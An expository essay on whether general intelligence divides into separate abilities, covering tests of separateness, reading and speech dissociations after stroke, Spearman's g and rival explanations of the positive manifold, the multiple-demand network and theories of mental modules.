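# Dividing general intelligence into component abilities

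## What it means for abilities to be separate

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers often divide it into parts, commonly including language, tool use, memory, counterfactual thought (working out what would have happened had something been different) and theory of mind (attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and using them to predict behaviour). Anyone who makes such a list assumes that the items are separate abilities. But researchers have meant several different things by "separate", and their tests for it may give different results.

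### Where the lists come from

The oldest lists of mental abilities come from faculty psychology, the doctrine that the mind is divided into faculties, each doing its own kind of mental work. Thomas Aquinas held a version of it in the thirteenth century, and in the eighteenth Thomas Reid named more than 43 faculties. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, thought the doctrine confused classification with explanation. "Memory" is a name for a class of mental events, but psychologists had come to treat it as a force that stores ideas. Wundt's objection still applies, because naming an ability does not explain how it works or show that it is a single thing.

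Mental testing produced a second group of lists of abilities. Kyllonen recounts in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* that the early tests mixed samples of schoolwork, such as spelling, with laboratory tasks, such as judging pitch. During the Second World War, the US Army's air arm added tests of mechanics, foresight, planning and many other abilities. Researchers sorted the scores by factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved dimensions, and arrived at roughly eight to ten broad abilities and 80 or so narrow ones. Because the tests were meant to tell people apart, this approach can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree. Such an ability produces no differences in score, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

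Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, tend to list abilities that someone once proposed as uniquely human, including language, tool use and theory of mind.

In AI, the lists partly reflect how researchers divide their work. Kyllonen points to a popular textbook with chapters on problem solving, planning, learning and perception. AI researchers now need lists for evaluation too. They most often evaluate language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and often name a benchmark after the ability they hope it measures. Kyllonen considers using the list developed for testing people, because it comes with a justification for choosing some tasks over others.

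### Tasks, abilities and mechanisms

Adding 47 and 38 is a task. An ability is what a person, animal or machine can reliably do across a class of tasks, such as adding any two numbers below 100. A mechanism is the process that produces the ability, and addition has several. One person remembers that 7 and 8 make 15, keeps the 5 and carries the 1. A child counts up from 47 on their fingers. A shopkeeper uses a calculator.

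A person adding in their head, a child counting on fingers and a shopkeeper using a calculator will get identical scores on a page of short sums if all three are careful, so three mechanisms can serve one ability. The mechanisms fail in different ways. An interruption can make the first person forget a carried 1, while the child has to stop if given a bag to hold, and the shopkeeper has to stop if the battery runs down. Changing the task also reveals differences, since six-digit numbers are too large to count on fingers but hardly affect the shopkeeper. The calculator also multiplies as readily as it adds, which means one mechanism can serve two abilities, and evidence that two abilities are separate is therefore not enough to show that they depend on separate mechanisms.

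Tasks do not correspond one-to-one with abilities either. A poor reader may fail 47 + 38 when it is presented as a story about apples, even if they can add the numbers. Kyllonen quotes the intelligence researcher Wendy Johnson: "we have no tasks that uniquely measure any one particular ability or skill".

### Four tests of separateness

A good list, in Kyllonen's view, has little conceptual or empirical overlap between its abilities. That already suggests two tests, one of definitions and one of scores. Brain damage supplies another, and the growth of children and the variety of species supply a fourth. For any two abilities A and B:

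1. Logical. Someone can specify A completely without mentioning B.
2. Statistical. Skill at A does not predict skill at B across a group of people, animals or machines.
3. Causal. Damage or deliberate interference can remove A and leave B intact.
4. Developmental and evolutionary. A appears without B, in children of some age or in some species.

Each of these tests except the statistical one has a direction, so A may be possible without B even when B is impossible without A. The four tests also need not agree, because they concern different facts. For example, the strength of a person's left leg predicts the strength of the right one very well, but either leg can break alone.

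### Reading and understanding speech

The abilities to read and to understand speech make a good test case because most people use both every day and researchers have studied them in all four ways.

The logical test depends at once on what "reading" means. On an influential model called the Simple View of Reading, which *Annual Research Review*, a survey of reading disorders, sets out, reading comprehension is the product of two things:

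reading comprehension = decoding × linguistic comprehension

Decoding is turning print into speech. Because the model multiplies, a zero on either side gives zero overall. An English speaker who has learned Spanish spelling rules but no Spanish can pronounce a page of Cervantes and understand none of it; a Spaniard who never learned the alphabet does no better with the page. So understanding speech passes the test easily, since nobody needs to mention print to say what it is. Decoding passes too, more or less: its definition mentions the sounds of words but not their meanings. Reading comprehension fails, because understanding language is one of its two factors. (What it requires is language, strictly, and not hearing. Some people who were born deaf read well.)

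The scores show the same split. Lervåg, Hulme and Melby-Lervåg (2017), in *Unpicking the Developmental Relationship Between Oral Language Skills and Reading Comprehension*, followed 198 children for five years from the age of seven and a half. At the start, a child one standard deviation better at listening comprehension was 0.70 standard deviations better at reading comprehension, with decoding held equal. The corresponding figure for decoding was 0.40. General oral language skill, however, correlated only weakly with decoding. In these children, understanding speech was therefore closely tied to reading in the sense of comprehension but nearly separate from reading in the sense of decoding.

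Their data also show the multiplication in the model. If reading comprehension is the product of decoding and listening comprehension, then each gain in listening comprehension should help good decoders more, because poor decoders cannot apply much of their listening comprehension to a text. In a version of the model that allows for this effect, the 0.70 rose to about 0.85 among children one standard deviation above average in decoding and fell to about 0.51 among those one standard deviation below.

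Correlations between abilities also change with schooling. *Converging Development of English as Foreign Language Listening and Reading Comprehension Skills* tracked upper secondary pupils in Germany and found that the correlation between the two skills rose from 0.55 to 0.74 in about two years. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so that share rose from 30% to 55%. A statistical test of whether two abilities are separate may therefore give a different result for another group, or for the same group two years later.

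The causal test gives the most striking results. *rTMS over bilateral superior temporal gyri combined with auditory-speech training* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-year-old woman who had had two strokes, one affecting each temporal lobe. She had normal hearing on a standard test, spoke fluently and recognised 23 of 24 environmental sounds. Before treatment, she matched only 13 of 40 spoken words to the right picture, but all 40 when the words were written. Her family communicated with her mainly by writing and gestures. *‘I Can See Letters but Cannot Read Sentences’* (Gnieber, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 66-year-old woman with the opposite problem. After a stroke at the back of the left hemisphere, she understood speech and could write full sentences to dictation, but moments later she could not read what she had written.

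Each ability, then, can be lost while the other remains, a pattern that neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. It is harder to tell exactly what each patient lost. Chen and colleagues place their patient's fault in the analysis of speech sounds, before words reach their meanings. She scored 36 out of 36 on a test of word meanings in print and 0 out of 36 by ear. Gnieber and colleagues think that visual information no longer reached their patient's language areas. Both women had lost one route to the meanings of words, but the process that turns words into understanding seems to have survived in both, and it may well be the same process for print and speech.

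Results from larger groups of patients are more mixed. Harrington, Kristinsson and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating reading and auditory comprehension in persons with aphasia*, tested 70 people after left-hemisphere strokes, 62 of whom had aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. Comprehension of speech accounted for 26% of the variation in reading comprehension when the patients completed sentences, and for 44% when they followed commands. Some of the difference between reading and listening may come from the tests. Patients had to say the word missing from a spoken sentence but pointed to one of four options for a written one, so a patient who understood both sentences but could not find the word would fail only the spoken test. Poor reading of sentences was associated with damage low in the temporal lobe, towards the visual areas, while poor understanding of spoken sentences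 was associated with damage to a long fibre tract higher up. But Harrington and colleagues looked for the sites associated with each deficit after subtracting the effect of the other, which tends to hide any region that both kinds of comprehension need.

By the developmental test, speech and reading are clearly separate, at least in one direction, because children understand speech years before they read. Whole societies have also had speech without writing. Harrington and colleagues date the first record of a written alphabet to only 3,000 years ago, though other kinds of script are a couple of thousand years older. Natural selection has had very little time to build a mechanism for reading, and for most of that time most people could not read. Yet a stroke can remove reading and spare speech. Practice in childhood must be enough to build a mechanism that can be damaged on its own, so a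 clean causal separation is poor evidence that an ability is innate or that it evolved for its present use.

### Separateness by degrees

The tests so far treat abilities as either separate or not, but the results keep falling somewhere in between. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, offered a way to describe such cases in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible, while those inside each part are strong.

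In Simon's example, a building's outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within a room are almost equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

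Let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of temperature difference between them. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. If we write these rates in a square table, keeping the cubicles of each room together, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value, ε. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough to predict what will happen.

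Reading and listening fit this picture rather well. A stroke can suddenly destroy one and leave the other unchanged. Over years of schooling, they affect each other, or at least move together. In the children whom Lervåg, Hulme and Melby-Lervåg followed, listening comprehension at the start predicted how fast reading comprehension grew up to the seventh grade. Vocabulary, grammar, inference and verbal working memory (holding and changing a small amount of verbal information while using it) were related to listening comprehension only through what the four had in common. This shared component is something like the single thermometer, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in listening comprehension. The comparison is loose, because a correlation between children does not measure a rate of flow.

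If separateness comes in degrees, the number of parts depends on the threshold ε. Simon illustrates this with chemistry. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds, which can link one molecule to another, have about 10. If the threshold is just below the covalent bond energies, the parts are molecules. If it is below the hydrogen bond energies, molecules joined by hydrogen bonds count as a single part. Similarly, a list of nine abilities and a list of 80 can both be accurate at different thresholds, so the number of abilities is defined only for a given threshold.

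Simon also allowed for exceptions to this pattern. In an economy, most industries deal heavily with a few others, but consumption is strongly connected to nearly all of them. Working memory may be a similar exception in the mind, since almost any difficult task uses it.

One reason to expect minds to have nearly separate parts comes from Simon's argument about how complicated things develop. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 pieces. Each time they add a piece, there is a 1 in 100 chance that an interruption makes the unfinished work fall apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and finishes 44 times in a million attempts. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, then combines those into larger groups, and completes nine of every ten groups he starts. By Simon's estimate, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon thought that evolution,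 for the same reason, will reach complicated forms much sooner where stable intermediate forms exist.

That gives some reason to expect parts in an animal's brain, but less reason to expect them in a language model, because training typically adjusts numbers all over the network at once instead of fixing finished pieces in place one after another. Simon also had a doubt about the general case, because complex systems that are not nearly decomposable may largely escape human observation and understanding. Following them would mean tracking every interaction between their smallest parts. He left open how far the world really comes in parts and how far people notice only the portions that do.

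## General ability and the correlations between mental tests

Few mental abilities are statistically independent of one another. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem very different. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes that the pattern exists, but researchers disagree about whether it comes from a single general ability.

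### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and their skill at telling one pitch from another. Every correlation was positive. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French and at 0.66 with pitch discrimination. The weakest correlation, 0.40, was between the two musical measures.

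Spearman proposed that every score combines a general ability, which he called *g*, with a specific ability that only that test requires. Suppose we measure *g* and the specific abilities so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they are all independent of one another. A person's score on test *i* is then

score<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>*g* + √(1 − λ<sub>i</sub>²) *s*<sub>i</sub>

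where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the specific ability and λ<sub>i</sub> is the test's loading, which is its correlation with *g*. Any two tests have only *g* in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 correlate like this:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (loading 0.8) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test B (loading 0.7) | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
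| Test C (loading 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings. The square of test A's loading is the product of its two correlations divided by the remaining one: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Like any squared correlation, 0.64 is also a share of variation, so *g* accounts for 64% of the differences in score on test A. It accounts for 49% on B and 36% on C, or about half on average across the three tests.

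Three tests are a weak check on the theory, because most sets of three positive correlations will fit some set of loadings. Four tests are a stronger check. If a fourth test, D, has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with A, B and C at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If one factor explains all the correlations, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives the same answer each time. Here, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. In real sets of tests, these products often differ. Another English psychologist, Cyril Burt, showed that some tests correlate more highly with each other than *g* allows, so there must also be factors that only some tests share.

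### From one factor to a hierarchy

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in place of *g*. He identified them using a version of factor analysis he had devised to find several factors at once. At first he treated the abilities as independent, but he later allowed them to correlate, which let other researchers extract a general factor from them.

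John Carroll settled much of the argument about structure in 1993, when he reanalysed 461 datasets and arranged the results in three levels, with the general factor at the top. His scheme later merged with a similar one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, whose broad and narrow abilities Kyllonen considers for AI. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* (2025) lists the broad abilities below the general factor, including fluid reasoning (solving new problems that can't be answered from stored knowledge), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills), visual-spatial ability, auditory processing and short-term memory. Carroll thought the evidence for the general factor was overwhelming, but Horn never accepted it. They could still share a theory because they agreed on the broad abilities and on the fact that these correlate.

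*g* usually accounts for about half of the variance in people's scores on a set of mental tests. In one Scottish sample that took the 11 subtests of a standard adult intelligence test, the loadings on *g* ranged from 0.83 for vocabulary to 0.48 for a speeded task of matching symbols to digits, and the squares of the 11 loadings average 48%. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024), which looks for a similar factor in birds, also gives about half as the usual figure for people. The rest of the variance comes from broad and narrow abilities and measurement error. Some pairs of tests can still be nearly unrelated. In the Scottish sample, assembling puzzles and repeating digits correlated at only 0.14.

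Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, went further than Thurstone and proposed a set of different intelligences, among them musical, bodily-kinaesthetic and interpersonal intelligence. If these vary independently, a musical test should hardly load on *g*. In Spearman's data, however, musical ability loaded at 0.65 and pitch discrimination at 0.67. Those data came from one old sample of schoolchildren and can't settle the matter for bodily skill or self-knowledge, which Spearman did not measure. But *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute the theory because so little evidence supports it. Gardner may well have been right that people can excel in all these ways, but his claim that the intelligences are independent is weak.

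### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman, accepted the correlations but showed that they could arise without *g*. In his model, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, and each test uses a random share of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same processes.

Say there are 10,000 processes, each of which varies equally between people. Test A uses 6,400 of them, test B 4,900 and test C 3,600, so their shares are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Because the selection is random, about 64% of test B's processes, or 3,136, will also be among test A's. To get the correlation, divide the number of shared processes by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56. In general, for *N* processes and shares *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub>,

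*r*<sub>ij</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>*N* ÷ √(*p*<sub>i</sub>*N* × *p*<sub>j</sub>*N*) = √(*p*<sub>i</sub>*p*<sub>j</sub>)

The correlation between A and C is therefore √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and between B and C it is √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42. The resulting table is identical to the one from Spearman's model, so no one could tell from the table alone which model produced it.

Thomson's model contains a quantity that behaves like *g*. If we add up how well each of a person's 10,000 processes works, the total correlates with test A at √0.64, or 0.8, the same as test A's loading on *g*. But two people with the same total can have quite different strengths, and nothing in the brain has to correspond to the total.

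### Four explanations of the positive manifold

Spearman thought of *g* as a real cause, a kind of mental energy. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this view to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings roughly agree because they all respond to one real thing, temperature. It compares the alternative, that *g* only summarises test scores, to an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but does not make any of them succeed. If *g* is like temperature, something in the brain should correspond to it, and altering that should alter every ability. Researchers have suggested processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency, among others. Several of these are related to test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single cause.

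On Thomson's sampling view, a test that uses more processes should load more highly on *g*. Complicated tests often do. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating it forwards. But the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed out that some very narrow tests also have high loadings, and that forward and backward digit span correlate only modestly although they look closely related. They also objected that brain damage can be very selective, whereas sampling seems to predict that it would slightly impair every ability. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt whether all these observations are robust. The objection about brain damage also depends on the assumption that the processes a test uses are scattered across the brain. If they are close together, a small injury can damage many of them at once.

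Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a sampling theory with much less randomness than Thomson's. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, each test item needs some processes specific to its subject matter, such as words or shapes, and some domain-general ones, chiefly the executive processes that direct attention. No single process is necessary for every item on every test, so the theory has no general ability. The main difference from Thomson's theory, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, is that tests use the domain-general processes more often than the specific ones, so most of the overlap between tests is in the domain-general processes.

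*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, in Kovacs and Conway's theory, strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but domain-general processes cannot compensate for each other. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to keep a goal in mind and ignore a tempting wrong answer. A person who manages the first 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time will manage both only 27% of the time, if the two are independent. One weak executive process can therefore lower scores on many kinds of tests. The theory predicts that tests with heavy executive demands will load most highly on *g*, and that *g* will be close to fluid reasoning.

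The remaining explanation, mutualism, is that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, introduce it with an analogy to lakes. If some lakes scored better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish, the effects of the plants, animals and water on one another could explain the pattern without a general lake factor. In the same way, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

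The model borrows its equation from population biology. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the level of process *i* in one person:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>

The first term is growth that the process would achieve alone. It proceeds at a rate *a*<sub>i</sub>, starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit *K*<sub>i</sub>. The second term adds the help it gets from every other process, and *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the help from process *j*. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

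*x*<sub>i</sub> = *K*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

In words, a process ends up at its own limit plus a bonus from all the others.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of one another. The final levels did not correlate when every *M*<sub>ij</sub> was zero, but when every *M*<sub>ij</sub> was 0.05 they correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the 16 equations together for this second case gives each final level as (*K*<sub>i</sub> + 0.2*S*)/1.05, where *S* is the sum of the person's 16 limits. *S*, like Thomson's total, is not a thing in the brain, but because every final level depends on it, the levels correlate at 1.04/2.04, or 0.51.

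The model also works when some of the interactions are zero or negative. When Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues made interactions stronger within four groups of processes (0.08) than between them (0.02), factor analysis produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations can produce a positive manifold, so its existence favours none of them. Finer details of the correlations help a little. If *g* affects tests only through the broad abilities, the ratio between a test's loading on *g* and its loading on the part of its broad ability not due to *g* must be the same for every test of that ability. A "bi-factor" model drops this requirement and lets *g* affect each test directly. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024)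 report that the bi-factor model outperforms the higher-order model in more than 90% of direct comparisons. They then generated 3,000 artificial datasets, 1,000 from each of the two factor models and 1,000 from a network in which the abilities affect one another directly. When they fitted the factor models to the network data, the results were consistent with those from real tests, and the bi-factor model again usually fitted better. The bi-factor model can therefore outperform the higher-order model even when no general factor produced the data.

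Following people over time gives a better test. If *g* drives growth, it should make vocabulary and reasoning improve together. In Cattell's older "investment" theory, reasoning helps people acquire vocabulary, but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. Mutualism predicts that each helps the other. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted the data best. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also showed by simulation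 that a dataset like theirs would almost certainly have favoured a rival model if that model had been true. Neither study manipulated vocabulary or reasoning, however, so something else, such as good schooling, might have raised both.

Newer results complicate the idea that *g* drives growth. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) tested children from about six years old in three successive years. The pattern of correlations between children hardly changed, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. If a stable *g* set the pace of growth, we would expect the same children to improve most each year. Across four studies, *g* was very weakly related to change within individual children.

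Brain damage provides evidence closer to that of an experiment. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, argue that a good theory must allow one ability to be damaged without impairing the abilities correlated with it, because small lesions of the cortex cause local rather than global deficits. This requirement rules out models in which damage to one ability must impair the others. They judge that bi-factor models and Thomson's sampling model meet it best.

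Whether mutualism fits the evidence from brain damage depends on when the processes interact. In the simulated mind with 16 processes, where everyone has limits of exactly 3, every process settles at 12. If one process is removed and the equation keeps running, the other 15 sink to 10. That drop is nearly three standard deviations in the simulated population, a severe general loss that most small strokes do not cause. If the interactions matter only while abilities are growing, an adult can lose one ability and keep the rest, but the same damage in early childhood should impair the others too. The lesion evidence from adults therefore counts against permanent strong coupling but is only weak evidence about coupling during development.

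### The multiple-demand network

A part of the brain would be a natural candidate for a basis of *g* if damage to it impaired a wide range of abilities. The British neuroscientist John Duncan has proposed the multiple-demand network as such a basis. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* places this network mainly along the sides of the frontal lobes and in a groove of the parietal lobes. Brain scans show that it becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including tests of working memory, response suppression and attention switching.

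Duncan thinks that the network divides a complicated task into steps and applies the right rules to each. One of his experiments shows how this can go wrong. People watched pairs of letters and digits flash by, with instructions to read out only the letters on one side and to switch sides on a cue. Some could repeat the instructions perfectly but still failed to follow them. According to *Binet's Error*, Duncan also has an answer to the old puzzle of why patients with frontal damage often keep a normal IQ. Intelligence tests measure stored knowledge as well as fluid reasoning, and the knowledge can survive the damage.

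Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested 80 patients with lasting damage to limited areas of the brain. They used scans of healthy people to work out how likely each damaged spot was to belong to the multiple-demand network, and estimated each patient's fluid reasoning before the damage from age and a reading test. Patients with more damage to the network had lost more fluid reasoning (a correlation of −0.30). Damage to the brain's language areas was not related to this loss (0.04), but it predicted how few words patients could produce beginning with a given letter. The correlation with network damage is real but small, accounting for about 9% of the differences between patients.

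Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in a larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. They gave 227 patients a 12-item test that involved completing patterns of shapes. Healthy people averaged 8.7 correct answers, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Among the 176 patients with scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the score. But only 23 of them had no damage to the network, so the comparison between patients with and without such damage is weak. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured extent as the percentage of the lesion that fell inside the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues measured volume. By percentage, a small lesion wholly inside the network counts as more extensive damage than a large one half inside it.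 The result is therefore weaker evidence against Duncan than it first appears, though it gives good reason to think that some parts of the network matter much more than others.

Studies also disagree about which side of the brain is involved. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network* (2023), a study of 643 patients, links poorer control of attention to damaged connections on the left. Cipolotti's group had earlier found that right frontal damage impaired reasoning about patterns, while left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. The type of test material may therefore explain some of the disagreement, and fluid reasoning may itself have parts.

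Even the strongest evidence for the network would not settle how it relates to *g*. Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, derived *g* from the scores of 241 patients and linked it to frontal and parietal areas and the fibres between them. They interpret this as evidence of a system that combines several kinds of processing. Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues (2012), in *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, used simulations based on brain scans to show that *g* can arise because most tasks use several networks at once, which is close to what process overlap theory predicts. The network's role also has limits. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, report that loss of fluid reasoning predicted patients' trouble with several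 standard laboratory tests of executive control, but not their trouble with a more lifelike task.

### Correlations between people and parts within a person

Correlations between abilities therefore do not prove that they are a single ability. Thomson's 10,000 processes produce the same table of correlations as a single general ability would, and some patients have lost either reading or the understanding of speech while keeping the other, although the two are closely correlated.

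A single ability also need not produce a high correlation. Two short, unreliable tests of exactly the same thing will correlate poorly. If errors make up half the variation in each, the correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.5. Spearman worked out how to correct for this problem. The correlation also depends on who takes the tests. In a class where everyone had the same *g*, tests A, B and C would not correlate at all, though on Spearman's theory *g* would still contribute to every answer.

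All these correlations are between people, but a list of component abilities is supposed to name parts inside each person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether the correlations within a person match those between people. They had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties do nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about 100 days over six months, then examined which of each person's scores rose and fell together from day to day. These patterns differed from one person to the next and from the usual pattern between people, and the general factor was much weaker within people.

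Test scores can correlate differently across people than across days within one person, because the causes may differ. Genes and years of schooling vary between people and may raise or lower many abilities together, but they do not change from one day to the next. Sleep or motivation might, and may affect different tasks. So *g* can be excellent for predicting who will do well on the next test but poor for explaining how any one person does it. Daily changes in scores do not show how the mind is divided into parts either, since a bad night's sleep can impair two separate mechanisms at once.

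## Modules and what brain damage shows about them

Test scores are weak evidence about the mechanisms that produce them, so many researchers start with the mechanisms. A module is a mechanism that specialises in one kind of problem and has only partial access to information from the rest of the mind. If an ability such as language had its own module, that would be a strong reason to list it separately. Researchers disagree about how many modules the mind has, and about whether they can be identified by studying brain damage.

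### Fodor's modules

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of this debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine features of modules and counted a system as a module if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009) calls informational encapsulation the most important of these features. An encapsulated system can use only its input and its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

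Several of the other features go with encapsulation. A module is fast, typically taking half a second or less, because it has little information to search. It works automatically, so an English speaker can't hear spoken English as mere noise. Its outputs are "shallow", so vision might supply the concept of a dog but not that of a proton. The rest of the mind receives these outputs but has no access to the steps behind them. A module also deals with a narrow subject matter, such as colours or faces, has its own brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular schedule.

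Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules, but that central thought, which we use to decide what to believe and do, does not. Anything a person knows might bear on a new belief. A juror weighing an alibi may need to know about train timetables, tides or the witness's eyesight. The reasonableness of a belief also depends on how simply it fits with all the person's other beliefs. An encapsulated system cannot use all of this information, so it cannot carry out central thought. If Fodor was right, there may be a module for parsing sentences but not one for counterfactual thought, which can draw on almost any knowledge.

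Even perception may be less encapsulated than Fodor supposed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, although no single specialised system obviously handles both sight and sound. Some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that childhood surroundings help shape the visual system. Adult vision could still be encapsulated, since knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it.

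### Modules all the way up

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, extended the idea of modules to central thought, a view known as massive modularity. Our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby argued that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection should have produced many of them. The weak point of this argument is that a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might be just as fast and reliable.

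The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave another argument for modules, which resembles Simon's story of the watchmakers. Evolution builds complex things gradually, which is easier if it can change one part without disturbing the rest. But many biological traits do not change independently, and there seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without others growing too. Carruthers also argued that a mechanism with access to everything a person knows would be hopelessly slow. This does not follow, because a mechanism could have access to all that knowledge and search only part of it, as a reader does with a library.

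Carruthers had to weaken the definition of a module to make modules for central thought plausible. His modules can use some outside information, but not all of it. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), go further and define modules by functional specialisation instead of encapsulation. A mechanism can be specialised without being encapsulated, so part of the dispute is about what "module" means. Researchers also disagree about how many mechanisms deal with only one subject matter.

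There is little direct evidence for specialised modules in central thought. Some researchers proposed a module for reasoning about social exchange, such as spotting people who take a benefit without paying for it, but patients who reason badly about exchange also have other social impairments. The positive manifold would count against massive modularity if modules were independent, because independent modules should produce uncorrelated scores. But Carruthers allows modules to share parts, which can produce the correlations, as in Thomson's sampling model.

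### Core knowledge and modules that develop

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with a few specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge, including ones for objects, number, the actions of other agents and the layout of places. In the 1990s, Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in one corner of a rectangular room while toddlers watched, then turned the children around until they lost their bearings. The children searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often. Both corners have the long wall on the same side. The toddlers did this even when one wall was blue, whereas adults used the colour to tell the two corners apart.

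This looks like encapsulation, as if the children's system for layout could not use colour. Hermer and Spelke suggested that language later helps people combine the two kinds of information. But other researchers found that toddlers do use a coloured wall in larger rooms, so the limit is not absolute.

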